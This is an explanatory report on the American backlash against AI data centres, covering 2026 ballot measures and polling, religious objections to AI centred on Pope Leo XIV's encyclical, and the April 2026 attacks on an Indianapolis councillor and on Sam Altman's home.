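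A town can't escape these costs by refusing a data centre, because PJM's auction covers the whole region. A ban in a small Ohio city may keep out the noise, but it will barely change anyone's bill. During her campaign for governor of New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill complained that Virginia's data centres were "sucking all the power out of our market" (Wright, 2025, *Data centers powering the AI boom are pitting states against each other*). Abigail Spanberger, who was about to become governor of Virginia, said "We'll take the revenue" when a reporter read her the remark.

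### Water, noise, taxes and secrecy

Water use varies so much between sites that national averages are a poor guide to any one of them. According to *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025), neighbours of a Meta data centre in Newton County, Georgia, report problems with water pressure and quality, and the site reportedly takes about 10% of the county's daily supply. But Virginia's auditors found that most data centres there used no more water than a large office building. Much depends on the cooling system, because evaporative cooling uses more water but less electricity than the alternatives. In a drought-stricken part of Texas, even a data centre that uses a modest amount of water competes with ranchers for it.

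Noise is a narrower problem but easy to confirm. In Jerome Township, Ohio, residents near two Amazon data centres complained of a constant industrial buzz. A township trustee said in WVXU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* (2025) that the sound might comply with the rules as officials measure it, but that people still found it intolerable. Amazon said it had spent millions of dollars to make its sites quieter.

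The two sites also have ten-year tax abatements, which county officials approved and which cost the township revenue. Amazon said it had paid $1.1 million in property tax in the county in 2024 and supported 2,360 full-time jobs there, but didn't say how many were permanent jobs at the data centres. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centres with 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, but that figure includes construction workers. Virginia's auditors found that most of the economic benefit came during construction. Data centres can still bring a small place a lot of tax revenue, and in a CBS News poll more people thought they would help local tax revenue than hurt it. The dispute is usually over how much of that revenue officials have given up.

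Complaints about secrecy are often true. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, construction of a $3 billion data centre started 21 days after the public announcement. The mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer. He told Business Insider that otherwise neighbouring Fargo would have won the project and Harwood would have received no tax from it (Digi24, *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*). In Piqua, Ohio, city commissioners used an emergency vote to approve a Meta data centre without the usual three readings. Google has since said it will stop asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Truthout (2026).

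Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, who fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre, also object to who has to live beside these buildings. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that companies are more likely to put them in communities of colour, and describes the fight as part of a long history of environmental racism. That account fits Memphis better than it fits the newest projects, since most of the larger proposals are now in Republican counties, according to The New Republic.

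### What the polls found

Most Americans don't want a data centre near them. Gallup reported in May 2026 that seven in ten opposed one in their area. In September, Quinnipiac University found 72% of voters opposed, and NBC News found 69% opposed, including 45% who were "strongly" opposed. The polls' close agreement makes the result more credible, since their questions and samples differed somewhat. Truthout cites a December 2025 poll by Blue Rose Research in which Americans said they would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than a data centre.

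Republicans quickly turned against data centres in their own communities. According to The New Republic, their net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) fell from +36 in July 2025 to −30 in August 2026. A person who switches from support to opposition counts twice in a net figure, so a third of Republicans switching could have produced this 66-point fall.

Democrats remain more opposed than Republicans. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers reported on the academic news site The Conversation (2026), 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities.

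### What did voters ban in November 2026?

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive option in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Totals vary because trackers count different things. The Associated Press, in *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026), cites the firm Redbud Consulting, which followed 47 referendums in 12 states and found that voters had approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete. In both counts, the industry's only win was in Harwood.

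Ohio accounted for 21 of the measures, all of them local. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial result of each. There was no statewide ban, although an early report in The Conversation referred to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio". The campaign group Conserve Ohio had proposed a state constitutional amendment against data centres above 25 MW, but the amendment did not qualify for the 2026 ballot, and the group now hopes for 2027.

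| What was on the ballot | Measures | Places | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on all data centres | 3 | Granville, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky | 76–82% in favour |
| Ban above 25 MW | 7 | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton | 61–80% in favour |
| Ban above 7.5 MW | 1 | Urbana | 77% in favour |
| Reversal of a rezoning | 4 | Wilmington | At least 79% in favour of each |
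| Extra zoning review for large developments | 2 | Monroe Township, Sprigg | 60% and 53% in favour |
| Citywide vote on each large development | 1 | Grove City | 54.6% in favour |
| Financial guarantees and noise limits | 1 | Perry | 87% in favour |
| Proposals favourable to data centres | 2 | Ashville, Monroeville | 82% and 87% against |

News reports of "11 bans" in Ohio combine the three complete bans with the eight size limits. A 25 MW limit still allows an ordinary data centre, such as one that serves a hospital or a bank, but excludes the much larger sites that companies build for AI.

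Voters also recalled the mayor of Urbana and three city commissioners in Piqua, where the commission had rushed through the Meta project. The recalls may be a stronger warning to officials deciding on the next proposal than any size limit.

These towns were not typical, because more than half of the measures nationwide began as citizen petitions and so appeared where opponents were already organised. The 11 bans and limits won an average of 73%, but statewide opinion in Ohio is less lopsided. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and power limits. A statewide vote in 2027 could be much closer.

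The new limits may also not apply fully to projects that developers have already begun. State law often protects "vested rights", meaning permission to finish a project under the rules in force when it was approved. The developer Prologis says that Trenton's limit doesn't affect the data centre it is building there. A co-founder of Conserve Ohio replies that Prologis has done only site work, and that Ohio courts haven't settled when such rights begin. A developer sued Urbana after the city changed its zoning rules and adopted a moratorium. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the developer has offered the city $50 million to settle, and that the city could owe more than $100 million if it continues the case and loses.

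### Ohio's Senate race and Texas's new governor

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election. In Ohio, the Associated Press called the Senate race for Sherrod Brown, who had lost his Senate race in 2024. He beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, by 50% to 45.1%. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers", and a leaked memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". KJZZ's *Democrat Sherrod Brown wins Ohio Senate race* (2026) adds that NPR had not confirmed the memo's authenticity.

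In Texas, Hinojosa won 52.8% of the vote and became the first Democrat elected governor there since 1990. She had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed protections for residents, and she called Abbott's pause a pause "in name only". But President Trump, who supports data centres, said Abbott would have won if he hadn't become a "RINO" (a Republican in name only) in his last six months.

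Both winners had many other advantages. Brown was already well known in Ohio and attacked Husted over a bribery scandal at the statehouse. NDTV's *Sherrod Brown Flips Senate Seat In Ohio For Democrats, Ousts Republican* also points to tariffs, the trade war with Canada and the war with Iran, which had pushed up fuel prices. Hinojosa built her campaign around schools and household costs. Democrats also won the governorships of Georgia, Iowa and Nevada that night, so a national swing may largely explain the results in Ohio and Texas.

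The candidates' positions had also moved closer together. Husted had introduced a bill with stricter standards for data centres. In Ohio's race for governor, the Democrat, Amy Acton, wanted a conditional moratorium, but her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had also promised a pause, so her victory doesn't show that voters preferred a pause to no pause. In Wisconsin, a Republican pushed the Democratic candidate, David Crowley, into supporting a moratorium.

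### Did opposition to data centres win votes for Democrats?

Exit polls suggest that many voters cared about data centres, though few considered them the most important issue. In the NBC News exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called them crucial, well below the shares who said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. Both polls asked about data centres by name, which tends to make an issue seem more important to voters than it is. But voters angry about electricity bills may have counted data centres under the cost of living, so the polls could also understate the issue's influence.

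In an analysis published in The Conversation, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic differences. The article suggests that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have cost them votes.

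But a large gap would appear even if data centres had changed nobody's vote. Imagine equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, all loyal to their own party. If 76% of the Democrats and 52% of the Republicans oppose data centres, the Democrats' share of the opponents is

$$\frac{76}{76+52} \approx 59\%.$$

In the survey, 66% of the opponents who chose either party's candidate chose the Democrat (48 out of 73). So most of the Democrats' lead among opponents could be because people who already leaned Democratic were more likely to oppose data centres.

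Adjusting for party only partly solves this problem. People may have disliked data centres because a candidate they already supported attacked the projects. Or anger at rising prices may have turned the same people against both data centres and the president's party. The adjustment could also hide a real effect, since a Republican who left the party over a data centre would now tell a pollster that he was an independent. Researchers could test this better by interviewing the same voters before and after a developer announced a project near them, and comparing them with voters in similar places without one.

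The exit polls show the limits of the effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Data centres may have swayed the few percent of voters who decide a close race, but there is no evidence yet that they did.

### Is the revolt about AI?

Opposition to data centres seems to be mostly about bills, land and water, though dislike of AI makes these complaints more powerful. When The Conversation's researchers asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. Angela Huffman, an organiser against a project in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose AI.

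Republicans turned sharply against data centres between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while Americans' general concern about AI rose only from 50% to 52% in Pew's surveys. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain much of the swing. Rising bills, attacks by candidates and the move of new projects into Republican counties are better explanations.

Yet attitudes to AI still help to predict who objects. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Worries about noise and traffic alone also seem unlikely to explain why people would prefer to live near a prison. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that the buildings represent a fear "about being replaced by AI". He campaigns for AI regulation, so he has a reason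 to see it that way, but a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a worried person can vote against.

The ballot results also suggest that voters objected to data centres in particular rather than to all large developments. In Ohio, the three measures that covered big developments of any kind passed with 53% to 60% of the vote, while every measure specifically about data centres got at least 61%. Harwood's measure also covered industrial projects generally, and it lost by 325 votes to 105 after the mayor and the chamber of commerce urged voters to reject it. A town councilman said it could have hurt other businesses that wanted to expand. Four places are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a general dislike of construction does not fully explain the results.

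### How much construction has the opposition stopped?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industries, compared more than 300 local moratoria with records of individual projects. It found only three projects that were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Their combined capacity is about 2.3 GW, including 0.8 GW held up by New York's pause. That is about 6% of the 38 GW of new capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open across the country in 2027.

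Moratoria achieve little because they usually stop only new applications. Projects that already have permits can continue, and a six-month pause makes no difference to a developer who is waiting two years for electrical equipment. The 45 local moratoria in force in Michigan affected almost none of the state's planned capacity.

The count excludes the Texas permit pause. It also covers only moratoria, so it misses projects that a council rejected individually or a developer withdrew after protests. By a widely quoted estimate that includes such cases, local opposition delayed or cancelled $156 billion of projects in 2025. This probably overstates the effect, because developers often revive projects. In Buckeye, Arizona, a developer withdrew a $14 billion project and later announced a revised version nearby, with the mayor's support.

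Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* calculates that nine states, with 158.6 GW of planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. But developers announce far more than they build, and most of these politicians want a pause only until new rules are ready. In Texas, the permit pause ended on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost. Hinojosa has promised another when she takes office in January. It would last until new laws are passed, which requires the agreement of a Republican state senate.

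In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the consultancy Rystad Energy forecasts 121 GW of new data centre capacity in the United States from 2027 to 2030. It estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of that, and another year of pauses would delay more than 10 GW. Even then, it expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030. Ordinary construction delays are a bigger obstacle, since they already push nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

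These forecasts may understate the uncertainty about unannounced projects. A developer who sees officials losing recall votes in Ohio may never apply to build there, and no count of delayed projects would include that decision. Some of that construction would go to states with less opposition, and some perhaps abroad.

Rystad thinks the more lasting changes will be to what data centres have to pay. These changes have support from both parties. From January, Virginia will require large users to commit to 14-year contracts and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A company planning a 1 GW site there could have to put up $1.5 billion in collateral before connecting any servers.

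## Why do religious bodies object to AI?

Most religious leaders who criticise AI object to particular uses of it or to how few people control it. Hardly any want to stop it altogether, and some want useful tools sooner. Cheaper electricity and quieter fans would resolve many complaints about data centres, but not these religious objections. The Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, has published the fullest statement of them.

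Pope Leo XIV set out his objections to AI in an encyclical, a letter through which a pope teaches the whole Church. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The Vatican had already addressed some of the same issues in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments issued in January 2025. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the main change from the note is in scope and authority, because an encyclical has the full weight of Catholic social teaching behind it.

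### Why Leo thinks technology is never neutral

Leo argues that technology is "never neutral", rejecting the common view that only its users are good or bad. Pope Francis had explained the idea in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*, arguing that technical products shape how people live, often in ways that suit powerful groups. For example, a company that trains software to favour job applicants who are likely to stay for five years has made a moral decision before any manager uses the program. The software may mark down anyone who once left work to look after a parent, even if every manager who uses it is honest.

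If design involves moral choices, it matters who makes them. Leo writes that a "more moral AI" is not enough when only a few people decide what counts as moral, according to *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a Today's Catholic news report on the encyclical. His objection applies even to developers with good intentions. Anthropic, for example, publishes a long document describing the values it wants its models to have, but most of the people affected by those models had no part in writing it. Leo uses the Tower of Babel to describe a future that shuts out God and treats other people as a means. He includes "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak" in what he calls the "Babel syndrome".

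The pope argues that "the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs" (Semafor, *Pope calls for 'disarming' of AI in first encyclical*, 2026). A factory that cuts five jobs to avoid bankruptcy would seem to pass this test, and a profitable bank that sets out to replace half its staff would seem to fail it, but most cases lie in between. Catholic teaching also treats work as part of a person's dignity, not only as a source of income. Jacobs's survey doesn't entirely support this, since most workers said they would quit if they could keep their salary, though they may be wrong about what they would miss.

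The last chapter is about war. Leo wants "rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI, and wants countries to work for peace in ways that would slow the AI arms race.

### What "disarm" means

Leo's most quoted demand is that the world "disarm" AI. He told the audience at the launch that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences, according to the American bishops' conference (USCCB) in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. The word plainly covers weapons, but he seems to mean more, because he also told the audience that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical judgement. He probably also wants states and companies to stop treating AI as a means of gaining power over others.

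He acknowledges AI's benefits and doesn't mean that people should abolish it. He writes that asking for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI" isn't opposition to progress. That sentence is about adopting AI, not developing it. A hospital could wait two years before using a diagnostic model while its developer kept training stronger ones. Campaigners who want to halt the training of frontier models therefore can't claim that the sentence supports them.

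Leo asks governments for more active politics, "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities still have time to ask questions and take part. He asks companies not to cut jobs for profit alone. These are aims that lawmakers would have to turn into rules. Leo said at the launch that the Church had no technical answers and didn't want to displace the experts.

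### The parallel with 1891

The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the pope signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on factory workers. Leo XIII defended private property and condemned socialism, but he also argued that workers had a right to form associations, that employers owed them a living wage, and that the state should step in when employers harmed them. The present pope took his name partly because of that letter. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Leo XIV, soon after his election, described AI as part of a "new industrial revolution" that threatened "human dignity, justice and labor".

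*Rerum Novarum* had practical effects, but they took decades. Catholics founded trade unions and, later, Christian democratic parties across much of western Europe. In the United States, the priest John A. Ryan developed the encyclical's argument about wages in his book *A Living Wage* (1906) and helped draft Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913.

Leo XIII wrote about 80 years after the Luddites, when factories were long established. Leo XIV is writing less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, so he has a better chance of influencing what companies build. But the workers of 1891 could strike because employers needed them. The right to form a union, one of Leo XIII's best remedies, is worth much less if AI can do the work.

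### Bad uses and unaccountable power

Other religious bodies share many of Leo's worries but disagree about which uses of AI are wrong. In 2019 the ERLC, the ethics office of the Southern Baptist Convention, released a statement of principles on AI. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it, including the president of the convention, which is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, according to Christianity Today (2019). The signatories accepted military AI within the limits of just-war teaching and thought it might save lives, but they denied that anyone could hand moral responsibility for killing to a machine.

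Rabbi Daniel Nevins took a similar view of responsibility in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), which he wrote for Conservative Judaism's committee on Jewish law. He concluded that people remain responsible for what their machines do, and that a machine can't perform religious duties for them.

The Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders, including Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, joined in 2023, and Buddhist and other Asian religious leaders signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. Signatories promise AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. It is impressive that so many faiths agreed, but the promises are general enough for a company to sign without changing any of its products.

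Some objections concern only worship. The Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) contains no resolution on AI itself. In one proposal, however, the committee argued that digital tools can help a church but can't be one, and that nobody should perform a baptism virtually. Southern Baptist leaders also issued a statement on AI in ministry in June 2026, hosted by the denomination's publisher, Lifeway (2026). Like Leo, they rejected the idea that a tool can be neutral, because they believed every technology shapes how people see God, themselves and the world.

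American evangelicals have also objected to unaccountable power, though they usually discuss it as a question of who may make the rules. In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in asking Congress to reject a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a large budget bill. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had also opposed the measure, so it's hard to say how much the churches contributed.

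Léocadie Lushombo, a theologian who spoke at the encyclical's launch, applied the complaint about power to poor countries. She pointed to the mines in the Global South that supply minerals for AI hardware and said AI "can very easily be colonial".

### Is it wrong to make an artificial mind?

Religious objections to making minds at all are rarer than one might expect. They would be the hardest to satisfy, because no safety test or tax could answer them. Southern Baptists resolved in 2023 that "God alone has the power to create life", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023). But in the same resolution they welcomed the opportunities that new technologies offer and asked for care rather than a ban.

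Catholic leaders tend to deny that a machine could have a mind like a person's. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, stressed at the launch that AI can't reproduce the human capacity to suffer, grow and love. People who think artificial minds are impossible have little reason to forbid them. They are more likely to object to machines made to seem human, as Leo did when he warned of systems that simulate "human voices and faces".

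Jewish and Buddhist traditions contain more open views. In a story in the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who finds that the man can't speak and returns him to dust. Nobody in the story condemns Rava for making him. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a creature could count towards the ten men required for communal prayer, and decided that it could not. In conversations published in *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama told a group of scientists that he couldn't rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer. If that happened, a Buddhist might worry more about the machine's suffering than about the fact that people had made it.

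American evangelicals came closest to saying that some machines should not exist, in an open letter to President Trump on 21 May 2025. They wanted AI tools that cure diseases to be developed quickly, but did not want "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". About a dozen leaders signed, including Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, hosts the letter on one of its websites as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Unlike an objection based on the belief that only God may create minds, the signatories' objection would no longer apply if somebody worked out how to keep such machines under human direction.

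### What do believers think?

Religious leaders may not speak for their members, and researchers have published little on how attitudes to AI differ by religion. Lifeway asked American Protestant churchgoers whether they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. According to Baptist Press (2026), 28% were not concerned and 11% were unsure, which leaves about 61% who were concerned. But the question was about Christianity, not society, and the result can't show that churchgoers are unusually worried unless other Americans are asked the same question.

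In a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of Americans said AI should have no role at all in advising people about their faith in God.

Being religious might make people more willing to trust AI. Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported in 2023 that people who had just been thinking about God were more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, perhaps because they were more aware of human fallibility. Don Moore and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 and didn't find the effect. There is stronger evidence that religious people object to technologies that alter the body. In a 2016 Pew survey on gene editing, brain implants and synthetic blood, highly religious Americans were much more likely than others to say that these would cross a line. AI might meet the same resistance if companies started implanting it in people's brains.

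### What happened to stem-cell research?

Embryonic stem cells can become any tissue in the body, and in 2001 scientists could obtain human ones only by destroying embryos. The Catholic Church and many evangelicals regard an embryo as a human life. That August, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on existing cell lines, which are stocks of dividing cells that each descend from one embryo. Officials first counted more than 60 lines, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Scientists could still create new lines with private money.

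Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) by comparing how research changed after 2001 in the United States and elsewhere. American output was 35–40% below the level they would have expected, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. States also funded research, and in 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell work. President Obama lifted Bush's limit in 2009.

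Religious pressure therefore slowed embryonic stem cell research for a few years, then mostly changed where it happened and who paid for it. The moral objection had a more lasting effect through the scientist Shinya Yamanaka. He has said that he looked at an embryo under a microscope, thought of his daughters and wanted to find an alternative to using embryos. In 2006 he turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he did the same with human cells. Many scientists who never shared the religious objection now use his method. The evangelicals' distinction between useful tools and uncontrollable machines suggests that useful AI tools could similarly replace the machines they object to, if the tools turn out to be good enough.

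A funding limit would affect frontier AI much less, because private investors already pay for most of it. But governments are large customers, especially for military systems, so refusing to buy certain weapons would be the nearest equivalent to what Bush did.

### Why is there no treaty on human cloning?

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, nearly every government opposed cloning a baby, but they couldn't agree on a treaty. The Vatican, the United States and other countries also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research, while Britain and others wanted to allow it. Neither group would settle for a treaty that banned only the cloning of babies. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

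Congress deadlocked in the same way. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby, although almost nobody there wants it to be legal. Britain banned it in 2001 while allowing research on cloned embryos. Many other countries and some American states also ban it. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 without federal money.

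Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby, so opponents of human cloning got the result that mattered most to them. Religious objections are only part of the reason. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 cloning attempts, so scientists with no religious objection also thought cloning was far too dangerous to try on people. Few companies stood to profit from human cloning, while AI developers have much more to gain from continuing their work.

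### Do religious bodies calm the debate or harden it?

Religious bodies can keep a political dispute calm because their members vote for different parties and the institutions outlast elections. American Catholics, for example, are split between Republicans and Democrats. Southern Baptists are much more Republican, but in June 2026 they adopted a resolution against political violence (Bible Gateway, 2026). The resolution doesn't concern AI, but the text that the committee proposed condemned threats and vandalism whatever the cause, and told members not to treat opponents as "enemies to be destroyed". Although Southern Baptist resolutions aren't binding, a former head of the denomination's ethics office wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that they are a serious sign of what members agree on.

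Religious leaders' language could harden the debate over AI. A believer who sees AI as a new Tower of Babel may be as unwilling to compromise as a populist. Pope Leo's phrases "new digital slaveries" and "dehumanization" could encourage people to see engineers as wicked, even though he invited an engineer to speak at the launch. Religious positions can also become more rigid over time. In 1971 Southern Baptists supported laws that would allow abortion in some circumstances, including danger to a woman's emotional health. By 1980 they wanted to prohibit it except to save the woman's life, and the issue was starting to divide the two parties.

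The same could happen with AI if churches attach themselves to politicians. The evangelicals who wrote to Trump called him the "AI President" and said he was there by "Divine Providence" (Parks, 2025, *Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership*). They may have thought flattery was the best way to get the advisory council they wanted, a body to consider "profound ethical questions" (Quintanilla, 2025, *Evangelical Leaders Call on Trump to Lead with Godly Wisdom*). But believers who dislike Trump are less likely to listen to a warning about AI that begins by praising him.

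For now, religious bodies seem to do more to calm the backlash against AI than to inflame it. Most religious leaders object to particular uses of AI and to concentrated power, and a legislature can partly meet those objections, for instance by restricting autonomous weapons but not medical AI. If churches came to oppose artificial minds as such, the dispute would look more like the one over cloned embryos, where demands for a complete ban helped prevent a partial one.

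### What has followed from the encyclical?

The effects so far are mostly within the Church and in public debate. The Vatican's human development department has issued a kit to help Catholics study the text, according to Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*. The Church began meeting with Silicon Valley executives nearly a decade ago. At the launch, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", because ambition, competition and money influence developers. His request helps the Church to be heard, but it also gives Anthropic some moral credit before the company has changed anything.

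The evangelicals' letter to Trump was partly about machines that nobody could control. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasted the Vatican's approach with an American debate it described as obsessed with "theoretical 'existential risk'". Its view that fear of a runaway AGI is science fiction, and distracts policymakers from harm that is already happening, doesn't describe religious opinion very well.

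Few, if any, laws or products have clearly changed because of the encyclical. It may be too early to judge its effect, since it is only a few months old and Minnesota's minimum wage came 22 years after *Rerum Novarum*.

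## Could opposition to AI turn violent, and what would follow?

Opposition to AI has already turned violent in a few cases. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and a man allegedly firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Two attacks are too few to show that violence is growing, and most research suggests that violence loses a cause more support than it wins. Some researchers worry that serious unrest might help a leader use AI to seize power, or that AI might make strikes and revolts ineffective.

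### The attacks of April 2026

On 1 April an Indianapolis commission approved a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, according to Good Morning America (2026). Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor who had supported the project, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". The gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Police told WFYI (2026) that they believed it was an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. No arrest has been widely reported. Gibson still backs the project, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

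Four days later, police in San Francisco arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Authorities allege he threw an incendiary device at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's offices and threatened to kill anyone inside. Police say he was carrying a manifesto that called for killing AI chief executives and their investors (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*). California has charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and he also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

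His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. The court heard on 8 July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but the defence was not then seeking it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026). Police have also looked into whether he had help. They wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), though a phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

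Only the firebombing counts as an attack on Altman, based on what police and OpenAI have said about a second incident two days later. Police arrested two people after a possible gunshot near his house, but only for negligent discharge of a firearm, and OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman. Some accounts count it as a second attack. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), for example, describes two people shooting at his door.

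Stop AI, an activist group based in Oakland, California, had already feared violence from one of its own founders. The group formed in 2024 and wants a ban on AGI, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to one of its leaders, co-founder Sam Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared a few days later. The group feared he might attack OpenAI, so it warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, and his intentions remain unknown.

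### How people reacted

According to the newsletter jasmi.news, most prominent people in AI safety condemned the attack on Altman, including some of his harshest critics, but on Instagram "the reaction was different", which suggests that some users sympathised with the attacker. Instagram commenters are a poor sample of the public, but a poll about another attack on an executive suggests that such sympathy isn't confined to a few of them. After a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 68% of American voters considered the killing unacceptable and 17% considered it acceptable. Among voters under 30, 41% considered it acceptable.

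That figure is probably too high. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that surveys exaggerate support for political violence, partly because some respondents answer without paying attention. Also, very few people who excuse a crime would commit one themselves.

Others blamed the way people talk about AI. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman called on critics to tone down their rhetoric, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Moreno-Gama had joined an online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, and had written that AI executives were "gambling with your future".

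Warnings about extinction may well influence a person in a mental health crisis. Yet many people have read such warnings without hurting anyone, and the heads of AI companies have issued some of them. If the danger is real, staying silent about it would also lead to deaths. But calling executives psychopaths, as Moreno-Gama did, adds nothing to the warning and makes them easier to hate.

### Do two attacks make a trend?

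The title of the jasmi.news essay describes such incidents as "warning shots", and its author expects worse to come. She may be right, but two cases can't show it. Suppose attacks happen independently of one another at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of seeing exactly $k$ of them in a given year is then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

If the two April attacks were the only ones in 2026, the true average could be anywhere from about one attack every four years to about seven a year (95% confidence interval). Three attacks in 2027 would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the rate had changed.

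The first attack is unlikely to have inspired the second, which came four days later. Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel on 6 April, according to Maxwell, the same day that someone shot at Gibson's door. He had probably planned the trip from Texas before he could have heard the news.

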